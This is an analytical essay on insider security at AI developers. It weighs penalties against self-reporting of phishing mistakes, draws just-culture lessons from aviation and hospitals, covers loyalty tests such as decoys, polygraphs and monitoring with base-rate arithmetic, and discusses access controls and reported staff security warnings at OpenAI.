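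A security team should want to reduce the number of people who click and don't report it. Whether penalties do this depends on how willing people already were to own up. If 100 people click on a phishing email and only 6% report it, as at the logistics company, 94 stay silent. If penalties cut the number of clicks to 60 and nobody reports, 60 stay silent, so the company is still better off.

Suppose instead that 80% of the 100 report their mistake, leaving 20 silent. If penalties cut the clicks to 60 but the self-report rate falls to 50%, the number of silent clickers rises to 30. The company is worse off whenever the rate falls below about 67%. Penalties are therefore riskiest for a company whose staff already report their mistakes, because it has the most reports to lose. The assumed fall in clicks is also optimistic. It matches the difference in repeated password entry between the warning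 group and the control group in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, but part of that difference came from simply telling people about their mistake. If penalties reduced clicks by only 10%, a fall in the self-report rate from 80% to 77% would cancel the benefit.

Punishing people for hiding a known mistake, rather than for making one, would give them less reason to stay silent. Some airlines and hospitals go further and protect people who report mistakes. But a company that punishes silence has to show that the employee realised what had happened, which it can't do from logs.

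Some mistakes leave almost no trace. If the engineer at 6 pm reads a login code to a caller who claims to be from the help desk, the logs may show only a successful login to her account. If she tells a fake recruiter too much about how her team stores model weights, there may be no log at all. The company will probably find out about such mistakes only if she reports them, so frightening her does the most harm in these cases.

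## What is just culture, and does it raise reporting?

Under a just culture policy, an engineer who read a login code to a fake help desk could report it without fear of punishment, while a colleague who sold the same code could still be fired and prosecuted. Aviation regulators have made promises like this since the 1970s, and hospitals later copied them. Reports have often risen afterwards, but these promises usually came with other changes, so it is hard to say how much of the rise they caused.

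### Error, risky habit and recklessness

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents, described a just culture in 1997 as an atmosphere of trust in which people share safety information and know which behaviour is unacceptable. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by people from airlines, regulators and unions, he rejected a "no-blame" culture. He thought the no-blame cultures of the 1990s were better than punishing everyone but had no answer to people who wilfully and repeatedly did dangerous things. He estimated that organisations judge only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable, so staff could report the rest without fear. This is a rough figure based on "general indications" from some aviation organisations.

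David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, applied the idea to hospitals in *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (2001), using examples from blood transfusion. In one, a member of staff knows that she must label blood samples at the bedside, but the bright lights annoy the patient, so she turns them off and labels the samples at the nurses' station. There she picks up somebody else's sample by mistake, and her patient later has a bad reaction to the wrong blood. In another, a technologist who dislikes her supervisor forges an absent colleague's initials rather than ask the supervisor for a compulsory second check. The blood is correct and nobody is harmed. Marx considers the forger more culpable, because she consciously ignored a serious risk.

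By 2007, David Marx was sorting conduct into three classes, as shown in his interview with PSNet, a US government website about patient safety (*In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*). The health care article *Adverse event reporting and patient safety* gives a standard response to each. The last column of the table applies them to an AI developer.

| Conduct | Meaning | Response | Possible example |
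|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | Doing something inadvertently | Redesign the system | Typing a password into a convincing fake page |
| Risky habit ("at-risk behaviour") | Taking a shortcut that seems safe | Coaching | Approving login prompts without reading them |
| Recklessness | Consciously ignoring a serious risk | Possible discipline | Copying model weights to a personal laptop, knowing the danger |

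Marx wants managers to judge the choice a person made, regardless of the harm that followed. An engineer who falls for a simulated phishing email and one who falls for an equally convincing real one have made the same mistake, so by his standard they should get the same response.

Reason proposed a substitution test for deciding whether an error deserves blame. Reviewers ask whether a well-motivated colleague with equal competence and comparable qualifications could have made the same error in the same circumstances. If so, the person who made it is probably blameless. If not, the reviewers check whether poor training or inexperience explains the error before they consider negligence.

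For phishing, a company can count how many comparable employees clicked on the same email instead of imagining what a colleague would have done. But whether the people who clicked look culpable depends on how the just culture test is worded. If a lure fools 4% of staff, others clearly could have fallen for it, though most didn't. An alternative version of the test in the Global Aviation Information Network's guide asks colleagues whether they would have behaved any differently, and by that standard the 4% look culpable. That seems too strict for a company that runs phishing tests regularly. More than half of the staff at the Californian hospital system clicked at least once in eight months, so the stricter version would eventually have found most of them culpable.

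The substitution test can also excuse a bad habit that everyone shares. If a whole team leaves its laptops unlocked, each member can truthfully say that a colleague would have done the same. Marx's example is hand-washing. He puts doctors' compliance on their rounds at close to 50% and finds that hospitals accept it. In such cases, managers have to change the working conditions or what they expect of the whole team, since singling out one person would be arbitrary.

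### How aviation reporting schemes work

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, created a voluntary scheme for reporting safety problems and asked NASA to run it, expecting people to report more freely to an organisation that couldn't punish them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes what happens to a report.

NASA first checks whether a report describes a crime or an accident. If so, NASA sends it to the authorities with the names attached. From every other report, it deletes anything that could identify the reporter or anyone else involved. It stamps the time of receipt on the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, then returns the strip without keeping a copy. The regulator promises not to ask NASA for identities or use the reports in enforcement, except for those about crimes and accidents.

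Suppose a pilot accidentally strays into restricted airspace and files a report the next day. If the regulator learns about the violation from radar, it can still investigate and formally find that she broke the rules, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she produces the stamped strip proving she filed. If she does it again two years later, the earlier finding disqualifies her from this waiver, which requires a clean record for the previous five years.

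Denmark's 2001 law made it an offence for pilots, air traffic controllers and aircraft mechanics not to report safety incidents, and for anyone to reveal who had reported them. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that if a pilot reports a dangerous situation caused by a controller at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, the controller keeps his immunity only if he reports it too. Controllers therefore have a good reason to report before somebody else does.

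| | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the reporter's name | NASA, briefly | The investigators |
| Time limit for protection | 10 days after the violation, or after the person knew or should have known of it | 72 hours after the incident |
| What reporters avoid | Fines and licence suspensions | Prosecution and discipline based on their report |
| Main exceptions | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, incompetence, a violation in the past five years | Accidents, sabotage, substance abuse, gross negligence |

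Naviair's investigators can give managers a reporter's name only if the case involves gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about the person's competence. The company may still retrain controllers or take them off certain duties, as long as it doesn't do so to punish them. A controller who loses duties this way could easily feel punished, whatever the company's purpose.

### What happened to reporting in Denmark

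In 1997, before the law, freedom of information rules forced the Danish regulator to reveal the contents of the reports it received. It received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of its directors (Christensen, 2007). Publicity seems to have deterred people from reporting, although the accident investigation board also stopped sending the regulator supplementary information, which may explain some of the fall.

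The new law came into force in August 2001. Naviair's controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the first year under it, according to the Global Aviation Information Network. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, counts 3,617 reports from the whole industry in 2002. About 24% of them, or roughly 870, concerned air traffic control, which is consistent with Naviair's figure. Reports about flight operations, which pilots had also filed before the law, rose by more than 75%.

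The rise from 15 to 980 reports greatly overstates how much more willing controllers became to report. Reports of lost separation, when two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Controllers were already reporting these incidents before the law, so this roughly threefold increase is a fairer measure. Most of the other 930 or so reports probably covered minor deviations and technical faults, which the regulator had now told controllers to report.

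Even the threefold increase doesn't show how much immunity achieved by itself, because the law also introduced fines for failing to report and guaranteed confidentiality. Naviair also set up a department of investigators, briefed all its controllers and told reporters what it had found. The published counts leave out incidents that nobody reported, so they can't be used to calculate a self-report rate.

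The increase lasted. By March 2007 the regulator had received 20,722 reports, an average of about 3,700 a year. Reports of private pilots straying onto runways rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, after a safety campaign, and then fell to 9 in 2006. The campaign probably made runways safer, because the total number of reports held steady, which suggests that the fall didn't happen because pilots had stopped reporting.

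The Netherlands had the opposite experience. In 2000, police prosecuted three air traffic controllers over a runway incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport two years earlier. FlightGlobal cites the Dutch air traffic control agency's account of reporting after the prosecution as evidence that punishing individuals teaches staff to keep quiet.

Air traffic controllers resemble the few people at an AI developer who can copy model weights. Both groups are small and highly skilled, and computers record much of what they do. But a law protected the Danish controllers. An AI company can promise not to discipline an employee, but a new chief executive could withdraw that promise, and the company can't promise that prosecutors won't prosecute her.

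### Evidence from hospitals

Marx cites Harvard professor Lucian Leape's testimony to the US Congress that hospital reporting systems captured only 2% to 3% of major errors. Researchers seldom know how many errors occurred, so it is hard to study whether treating staff better raises the share that is reported.

Amy Edmondson, then a researcher at Harvard, ran into this problem in the 1990s. She expected hospital units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer medication errors. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, she surveyed staff in eight units while trained investigators spent six months looking for errors through patients' charts, visits and confidential reports. The rate of detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days across the units. Investigators tended to find more errors in units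 where staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly, with a correlation of 0.74.

Edmondson suspected that staff in the better-led units were more willing to reveal errors, rather than making more of them. She had some evidence for this. Coaching correlated at 0.79 with errors that investigators knew about only because staff had volunteered them, but at 0.31 with errors that also appeared in the charts. If good managers had caused more errors, coaching should have had a similar correlation with the errors in the charts. A colleague who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results also ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit.

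According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, managers in the more open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. In the punitive units, they tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made an error felt treated "like a two-year-old who had been bad."

The study is weaker than its fame suggests. With only eight units, the true correlation behind the observed 0.74 could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95. Edmondson also only observed the units, so openness could have come from something else that good managers have in common, such as experienced staff. She acknowledged that her data couldn't separate actual errors from detected ones. The study's most useful lesson for an AI developer is that a manager who ranks teams by reported mistakes might well penalise the most honest one.

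Later research hasn't settled whether just culture causes more reporting. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of studies on incident reporting, describes one in which nurses who had received training were almost three times as likely to file reports as nurses who hadn't. Nurses who felt their managers supported them also reported more. But conscientious nurses may be more likely both to attend training and to report.

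In *From blame to learning*, Badran, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tried to change managers' behaviour by teaching just culture to 70 head nurses at a hospital in Cairo. They gave questionnaires to 400 staff nurses before and after the training, and the answers indicated much less silence and much more error reporting. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing just culture itself, but it had no untrained group for comparison and relied on nurses' descriptions of their own behaviour. Some nurses may have given the answers they knew the hospital now wanted.

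*Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety*, a controlled study of junior doctors, shows why questionnaires can mislead. After a course on patient safety, the doctors were no more likely to say that they intended to report incidents. But the hospital's system registered 44 reports from its junior doctors in the eight months after the course began, up from 19 in the eight months before, and the increase lasted for another eight months. Doctors who hadn't taken the course also reported more, so either the habit spread or something else at the hospital had changed. The hospital didn't promise the doctors any new protection from punishment.

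*Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies published since 2021 on how hospitals treat staff after something goes wrong. Supportive and non-punitive hospitals generally had less distressed staff and fewer people who wanted to leave. But 40 of the studies measured distress or recovery, and none followed staff over time to see whether the hospital's response changed how often they reported incidents. Most of the studies collected data at only one point in time, so they can't establish whether supportive treatment reduced distress or less distressed staff rated their employers more highly.

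Credible protection probably increases reporting. The main evidence is from Denmark, where reports halved after reporters lost confidentiality and rose when the law restored it. Nobody has shown how large the effect of a non-punitive policy is on its own, and these studies did not test people admitting security mistakes.

### Who draws the line, and do staff believe it?

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has flown airliners, raised the best-known objection in his book *Just Culture* (2007). He argued that labels such as "reckless" are judgements that someone with authority makes after the act, usually knowing how badly things turned out. He therefore thought that who draws the line matters more than where they draw it. In later work he proposed a restorative approach, which begins by asking who has been hurt, what they need and who has a duty to help.

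Marx partly agrees. He doesn't think managers can just declare what counts as reckless, because staff have to understand the risks and accept the standard. He also found that hospital staff had very different ideas about how to hold a doctor and a nurse accountable when both had failed to wash their hands. An AI developer could have the same problem if its security team coached a famous researcher for something that would get a junior contractor a warning. The Global Aviation Information Network suggests that a group drawn from safety, operations, management and personnel should make these decisions, and that the department collecting reports should have no power to discipline. This makes it harder for one angry manager to decide alone, though it doesn't remove the problem of power.

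Kyriakeli and colleagues report that after one health service introduced a restorative approach, 19 incident reviews produced an average of 3.9 recommendations each, compared with 1.9 before. The service may have learned more from the incidents it investigated, or only recorded more, but these averages don't measure whether staff reported more incidents.

Staff may also doubt the promise. *Learning in radiation oncology* followed a radiotherapy department that introduced a new reporting system. The share of staff who believed the department had a no-blame culture rose from 83% in 2019 to 92% in 2021. But the share who felt encouraged to report rose only from 67% to 70%, and 23% of staff in 2021 had seen or suffered negative consequences after somebody reported an incident. Some of those consequences may have happened years earlier or at other employers. Even so, people who have watched a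 colleague suffer for reporting may believe in the policy in general but still hesitate to report their own mistakes.

Another objection is that immunity lets careless people go unpunished. The Global Aviation Information Network quotes both sides of an old legal argument about this. The American Law Institute thought that the prospect of punishment gives people an extra motive to take care. Its critics replied that punishment can't deter people from taking a risk they don't notice. The critics overstate their case, since far fewer people fell for test emails at the South Korean IT company after it announced penalties. People who know they may be punished for mistakes can slow down and look for risks they would otherwise miss.

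Excluding negligence from the protection would be a poor solution, however. In Marx's simplest example, a technologist goes to fetch blood for a patient, stops to answer a colleague's question, and then takes the wrong units. Marx classes this as both human error and negligence, because the hospital expects her to fetch the right ones. By that definition, almost any honest mistake is negligent, so a company that protected "errors but not negligence" would protect hardly anybody. The aviation schemes avoid this problem by excluding narrower categories, such as gross negligence or deliberate violations.

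Even a narrow exception gives people a reason to change their story. Marx asks whether the woman who labelled samples away from the bedside would have admitted it if she had expected punishment for breaking a rule. She might have claimed that she followed the procedure and had no idea how the mix-up happened. Similarly, an engineer who clicked a bad link on a personal laptop that she shouldn't have used for work might report the click but leave out the laptop, which is what the security team most needs to know. To get the whole story, a company would have to coach people who admit to shortcuts and discipline only those who were reckless.

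### When an attacker causes the mistake

Software companies have their own version of just culture. After a website fails, engineers often hold a blameless review, in which the people involved explain what they did, what they saw and why their actions seemed sensible at the time. If somebody deleted a live database by typing a command in the wrong window, reviewers would ask why the two windows looked alike and why one command could do so much damage. John Allspaw, drawing on Dekker, popularised the practice in a 2012 article about the online marketplace Etsy, and Google's engineers described their version in the book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). The case for blameless reviews rests mostly on practitioners' experience, not controlled trials.

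Many engineers at AI developers will already know blameless reviews. If a company holds one when an engineer takes down a service, but tells her manager when she clicks on a test phishing email, she will probably notice the difference and trust the security team less than her own.

For phishing, the NCSC similarly recommends a no-blame culture with a clear way to report and useful feedback, and wants staff to be able to report emails they have already clicked on. In its 2025 principles on security culture, it also asks organisations to build the safety, trust and processes that make people open about security. Reason's objection to "no blame" matters more for staff who handle model weights, where the same action could be a slip, a shortcut or theft, than for phishing, where people rarely click on a malicious link on purpose.

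An attacker also changes who deserves the blame. Unlike the bad weather a pilot faces, a criminal is hoping to catch somebody who is tired or distracted, and that person may be no more careless than colleagues who ignored the same email. But redesigning the system helps less than it does in aviation, because the attacker can study the new design and look for another way in.

Speed matters much more here than in the aviation schemes. By the time a controller reports that two aircraft came too close, the danger has usually passed. If the engineer who typed in her password at 6 pm waited the full 72 hours that Danish law allows before reporting it, an intruder could use her account for three nights. A company should therefore protect people who report as soon as they realise what has happened, and make clear that a late report is still much better than none.

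The security team also can't remove the employee's name, as NASA does, because it has to know whose login to shut off. Naviair's arrangement is a better model, since the investigators know who made the mistake but her managers normally don't. Many organisations tell line managers about risky behaviour, so this would be a considerable change for them. NASA's approach would suit less urgent reports, such as one from an employee who broke a rule and found an exposed folder of weights as a result. An outside body could remove the name and pass on the folder's location.

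A dishonest employee could abuse any of these promises. Someone who copies weights to a personal drive might blame a backup program, or even report the "mistake" first to look innocent. The aviation schemes protect reporters from penalties for honest errors, but investigators can still check their stories. Naviair's investigators compare controllers' accounts of serious incidents with radar and voice recordings. A security team could use logs in the same way, for example to see whether the employee had searched for the weights beforehand or switched off an alarm.

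A company could also copy the American five-year rule and withdraw automatic protection from anyone who repeatedly makes the same serious mistake. But the Global Aviation Information Network warns that repeated errors often come from a task that makes them likely, or from personal problems. Someone who moves model weights between servers every day will have more accidents than someone who does it once a year, so a second mistake is a reason to look more closely at the job as well as the person.

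## Can a company test for disloyal staff without treating everyone as a suspect?

If an engineer copies model weights to a personal laptop, a just culture policy protects her if she did it by accident, but not if she meant to sell them. A loyalty test tries to find out whether she is disloyal before any weights go missing. That is much harder than testing whether she can spot a fake email, because a test records only what she did, and somebody then has to work out why.

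A company can be fairly open about phishing tests. It can announce them, explain them afterwards and train whoever clicks, and someone who clicks by bad luck loses a few minutes. A loyalty test needs more secrecy, because a thief who knows which folder is the decoy will leave it alone. An innocent employee who sets off the alarm may therefore never hear about it or get to explain. She may lose her access or miss a promotion. If the company does confront her, she could lose her job, her reputation in a small industry and, if she is a foreigner, her visa.

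### What each method can detect

A decoy file can reveal a snooping employee or an outsider with a stolen login, but not a thief who already knows where the real weights are. An innocent engineer may also open one while clearing out old folders, or an AI agent she asked to find a dataset may open every file it can reach under her name. An alarm is stronger evidence of bad intent if it goes off only after several deliberate steps, such as asking for access and then copying the file off the network.

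To trace leaks, a company can give everyone a slightly different copy of a sensitive document. If ten sentences each come in two versions, there are 1,024 possible copies, enough for a company of 1,000. When a whole copy turns up in a newspaper, the wording shows whose it was. If the newspaper prints only five of the ten sentences, the company has up to 32 suspects. The method fails if the leaker paraphrases, and it can point to an innocent person if an intruder took the copy from their account. It also can't detect a thief who never publishes what she took.

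A fake recruiter tests whether an employee will give confidential information to a stranger. Looking for another job isn't disloyal, so only the disclosure should count, and even that sometimes comes from vanity or politeness. Real approaches are also hard to imitate. In *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), former FBI counterintelligence operative Eric O'Neill lists warning signs such as a relationship that moves unusually quickly, persistent questions about sensitive business, and encouragement to keep secrets. A spy can spend months on this. It would be cruel for a company to spend months befriending its own engineer as a test, but a single message from a fake recruiter is a poor imitation of a real approach.

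O'Neill was talking about executives, who may be the people a company is least likely to test. According to 虎嗅网, a former head of security at the chip-equipment maker ASML has said that 90% of companies ignore the risk of spies targeting their executives. That figure is a rough personal estimate, but a programme that tests only junior staff would miss some of spies' most valuable targets.

Monitoring software looks for signs of theft in how people use the company's systems. The adverts for investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic mention tools that gather security logs in one place, watch for sensitive data leaving the company, and detect sudden changes in someone's behaviour. Such software could catch an employee who downloads thousands of files at 3 am. It could also flag an engineer rushing to meet a deadline, and it will probably miss somebody who takes a little data every day.

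A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions. It works better when the questions concern a particular event, such as whether an employee took a certain file home yesterday. Screening everybody requires general questions, such as whether employees have ever revealed secrets to an unauthorised person, and even honest ones may not be sure of the answer. Since 1988, American law has barred most private employers from using polygraphs on staff, with exceptions such as investigating a specific theft. An AI developer therefore couldn't routinely screen ordinary employees this way, even though Verkada's security chief recommends lie detectors where necessary.

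### Why most suspects would be innocent

Suppose 3 of a developer's 3,000 staff are disloyal, and a test catches 2 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the loyal staff. The test would flag about 32 people, about 30 of them loyal, so a flagged person would have only about a 1 in 16 chance of being disloyal. To raise that chance to 50%, the test would have to wrongly flag only about 1 loyal employee in 1,500.

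Repeating the test puts more loyal employees under suspicion. If the company tests everyone once a year and false alarms happen at random, about 147 loyal employees will come under suspicion at least once in five years. In practice, the same people, such as those who work odd hours, would probably keep setting off false alarms. Fewer employees would then be suspected, but some of them would be suspected every year.

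This example is generous to the test. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which reviewed how the Department of Energy screened staff at its laboratories, includes a similar one. It has 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumes a polygraph more accurate than the research justified. The examiner can make the test easy to fail, which catches most spies, or hard to fail, which spares most innocent people.

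| Test | Disloyal staff caught | Innocent staff flagged | Chance that a flagged person is disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above (3,000 staff) | 2 of 3 | 30 | 6% |
| Polygraph that is easy to fail (10,000 staff) | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph that is hard to fail (10,000 staff) | 2 of 10 | 39 | 5% |

The Council found both options unacceptable for screening the department's staff. It also had little faith in the research. All 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy tested people about specific incidents, typically mock crimes in which the participants had little to lose. Polygraph examiners claim that such studies underestimate the polygraph's accuracy with people who have strong reasons to lie, but the Council found no convincing theory or evidence for this. It worried more that trained spies might learn to beat the test.

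False alarms may also fall unfairly on some staff. According to the Council, there is evidence that truthful people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe they are guilty. An AI developer worried about Chinese espionage could easily end up suspecting its loyal Chinese engineers, especially if its investigators already look at them more closely.

Doctors sometimes screen for an illness with an imperfect test, but they can follow up a positive result with a more accurate one. The Council found no such follow-up for polygraphs. It advised agencies that use polygraphs anyway to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for a decision about someone's job.

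A follow-up test can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. In the example with 3,000 staff, a second test with the same error rates would cut the number of innocent suspects from 30 to an average of 0.3. It would also clear some of the disloyal staff, leaving an average of 1.3 of the original 3 under suspicion. But two alarms from the same monitoring software aren't independent, because an engineer who works at night for good reasons may set off both.

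A company can also wait until it has a reason to test. If it tests 20 people chosen at random, it should still expect about 15 false alarms for every real catch, because the proportion of disloyal people is the same as in the whole staff. If it knows that one of the 20 leaked a file, the same test has a 67% chance of catching the culprit and flags only 0.19 innocent people on average.

### Does watching staff make them behave worse?

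Suspicion could give people a reason to misbehave. EQ Consultants' *Monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules* (2022) reproduces a Harvard Business Review article by Thiel and colleagues, who surveyed more than 100 American employees. Monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment. However, employers with a theft problem are more likely to install cameras, so the survey doesn't show that monitoring caused the theft.

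Thiel and colleagues therefore ran an experiment. They gave another 200 employees a series of tasks, told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who thought they were being watched cheated more. They were also more likely to hold the person in charge of the surveillance responsible for their behaviour, and the researchers think this weakened the participants' sense of right and wrong. Monitored participants cheated less if the administrator treated them respectfully and paid the reward they had expected.

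The article gives no figures for how much more people cheated, and cheating on a short task is very different from stealing model weights. Thiel and colleagues also accept that monitoring can deter specific offences, such as theft by restaurant workers, when the employer responds immediately.

A broader review suggests that the average effect is small. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined results from 70 samples. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour, which includes loafing and wasting the employer's resources. If half of a workforce were monitored, a correlation of this size would put about 54.5% of the monitored people in the worse-behaved half of the workforce, compared with 45.5% of the others. Monitoring was also associated with slightly more stress and slightly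 less job satisfaction, but it had no relationship with performance.

Much of the research on monitoring concerns employers who want people to work harder, and many of the field studies took place in call centres. An alarm on the server that holds the weights is much less intrusive than software that counts a clerk's calls. Ravid, White and colleagues found in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* that workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was transparent and less invasive. *Monitoring what and how*, a review of performance monitoring, cites earlier evidence that covert, continuous monitoring makes people think worse of their jobs and employers. An AI developer can therefore probably record every access to the weights without much damage to trust if it tells staff what it records and why, but secretly reading their messages would be riskier.

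### Giving staff fewer reasons to steal

In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Moore, Perl and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University recommend reducing insider threat through positive incentives such as flexible working, competitive pay and constructive supervision. They think that relying too heavily on constraints, monitoring and punishment can alienate staff and make the threat worse.

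They began with public information about three disgruntled insiders who had harmed their employers. All three seemed to feel unsupported by their organisation, but only two seemed disengaged from their work, and only one got a negative overall rating for relations with colleagues. Apparently someone can enjoy the job and get on with the team while betraying the employer, which makes the betrayal harder for colleagues to notice.

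Moore and colleagues then surveyed people who knew about insider cases at their organisations, and got usable answers from 23 organisations. Each respondent rated how well the organisation supported its staff and how often staff committed offences such as data theft and sabotage. On a five-point scale, organisations that scored one point higher for support scored about one point lower for frequency of offences. The true difference could plausibly be from 0.4 to 2.7 points.

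This is weak evidence that support prevents theft. The same person gave both ratings, so someone with a low opinion of their employer might have rated it badly on everything. Employers may also become less supportive after staff steal from them. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their sample doesn't represent organisations in general and that they haven't established cause and effect.

They also simulated an organisation of about 1,000 people over 20 years. About 150 were disgruntled at any time, and 0.2% of those attacked their employer each year, which produced about six incidents. When the researchers halved the rate at which people became disgruntled and raised the rate at which they recovered by 50%, incidents fell by half. But the model assumes that disgruntled people cause the incidents, so reducing their number was bound to reduce incidents. It leaves out spies who join under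 false identities and foreign governments that threaten a contented engineer's family.

*A New Best Practice* (2018), from Carnegie Mellon's CERT National Insider Threat Center, recommends positive incentives. That seems reasonable, because good management is worth having even if it prevents no thefts. *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence* presents supportive management as an addition to rules and monitoring, not a replacement for them.

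### The case for covert tests

Colleagues have nothing to report when a thief is careful. In almost 40% of the Department of Defense cases that RAND cites, somebody noticed a worrying sign before the arrest, so in most cases apparently nobody did. Those cases include only people whom investigators caught. Martin and Mercer (2025) warn in *I'm Sorry Dave* that organisations may never find the best insiders, and that they mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of insiders. Martin once ran the British agency CPNI.

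Better hiring checks wouldn't solve this problem. Most known insiders turned against their employers after joining, according to Martin and Mercer. Traits such as narcissism are associated with only a slightly higher risk, and security specialists still have no reliable way to predict who will become an insider. Even experienced spy-hunters can miss one. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) mentions Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who gave counterintelligence secrets to a foreign state, and notes that some insiders have hidden their actions for decades. A company that relies on decoys should therefore ensure that no one on its security team knows where all of them are.

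The stakes also favour testing, because an insider needs to copy the weights only once and the company can't get them back. If an investigator takes two days to check each of the 32 suspects discreetly, the checks take 64 working days, which costs far less than the tens of millions of dollars spent training the model. On this view, 30 false alarms are tolerable as long as the checks are quiet and the innocent lose nothing. The argument is strong, but it depends on investigators being able to clear people. They can easily show that an engineer had a good reason to open a folder, but showing that she isn't a spy is much harder.

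Covert tests may also deter people who never take one. Suppose that 1 in 20 of the files that would interest a thief is a decoy. Someone who opens 20 of them at random has a 64% chance of setting off an alarm. The company can announce that it uses decoys and keep only their locations secret, because uncertainty about which files are decoys deters people. The National Research Council similarly thought that polygraphs probably had some deterrent value, because people who believe in the test may behave better even if it is inaccurate. But the Council also warned that managers who believe in the test may neglect other precautions. Polygraphs may deter engineers at an AI company less, since anyone can look up the Council's findings.

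Police forces have used this kind of deterrence for decades. In a typical integrity test, an undercover investigator gives an officer a wallet full of cash as lost property, and the force checks whether all the money reaches the property store. Officers who know that any wallet might be a test have a reason to hand over all the money every time.

It is hard to tell whether these tests reduce misconduct. New York's police expanded theirs in the 1990s after a corruption scandal, but they also made other reforms, so any improvement could have come from those. No force appears to have compared stations where officers were tested with stations where they weren't. A falling failure rate might only mean that officers have learned to recognise the tests. Police unions have objected that random tests insult honest officers, but the effect on morale hasn't been measured well either. Some forces test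 mainly officers who have already attracted complaints, so they test fewer innocent people.

A wallet test is much easier to interpret than most tests an AI developer could run. An officer who pockets the money has stolen it, but an engineer who opens a folder named after an unreleased model may just be curious.

### Controls that don't depend on suspicion

A company can get many of the benefits of loyalty tests from controls that make theft difficult for everyone. It can require two people to approve any copying of model weights and limit how many people have access to them. It can apply both rules without accusing anyone, especially if they also cover the chief executive.

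Limiting access greatly reduces the risk, even without a loyalty test. In the example with 3,000 staff, the test catches two disloyal employees and misses the third. If the company instead gives access to only 20 people, and they are as loyal as the rest of the staff, there is about a 2% chance that at least one of them is disloyal. The real risk would be higher, because spies would concentrate on those 20. But the company would have fewer people to protect and wouldn't have to investigate 30 innocent employees.

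Requiring a second person's approval makes it hard for a thief to act alone. If the system picks the approver at random from the whole staff, a thief has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of getting one of the other two disloyal employees. Careless approvers are a much bigger problem. If they approve one request in ten without reading it, the thief's chance of success is 10%, or 150 times higher. Approvals also take up staff time. If 20 engineers each make five requests a week and each request takes a colleague five minutes, the group loses about eight hours a week.

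Martin and Mercer warn that a determined insider can usually get around access controls. Employees tend to keep their old permissions when they change jobs, so a list of 20 people will grow unless somebody keeps checking it. Controls on files also don't cover what an engineer remembers or overhears, and a written rule may not stop anyone, as OpenAI found when a recorder turned up in its executive conference room. So a company that holds very valuable weights may still want a few decoys and a small team to investigate alarms.

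A company can test the approval rule without doubting anyone's loyalty. It tells approvers that some requests will be fakes they should refuse, then counts how many they approve. Approving a fake is a mistake, so the company can respond with coaching or a clearer approval screen, without investigating the approver's private life.

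## Are staff at AI companies free to report security problems?

A fake approval request can show whether people follow a rule only if the security team thought of the rule. When the team has missed a weakness, it often depends on another employee to notice and speak up. Most of the public evidence on whether staff at AI developers can speak up comes from OpenAI, so it is a poor guide to the other companies.

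### Years of warnings at OpenAI

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that employees had taken security concerns to senior leaders and the board (*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, 2026). The employees argued that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily get sensitive information about the company's technology. Some came away believing that managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

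According to a longer version of the story in AsiaOne, staff were worried because OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could open it could also read the technical details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it. Staff had similar worries about research documents on GitHub and Slack. Prosecutors' account of the recording-device case fits these complaints, since they say the accused engineer used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

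OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain the model weights. Its spokesperson said that recent actions "show that programme doing its job". According to one of Reuters' sources, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a "security sprint" with outside researchers in November. The researchers come from Cathedral, the start-up whose agents got into Anthropic's business software.

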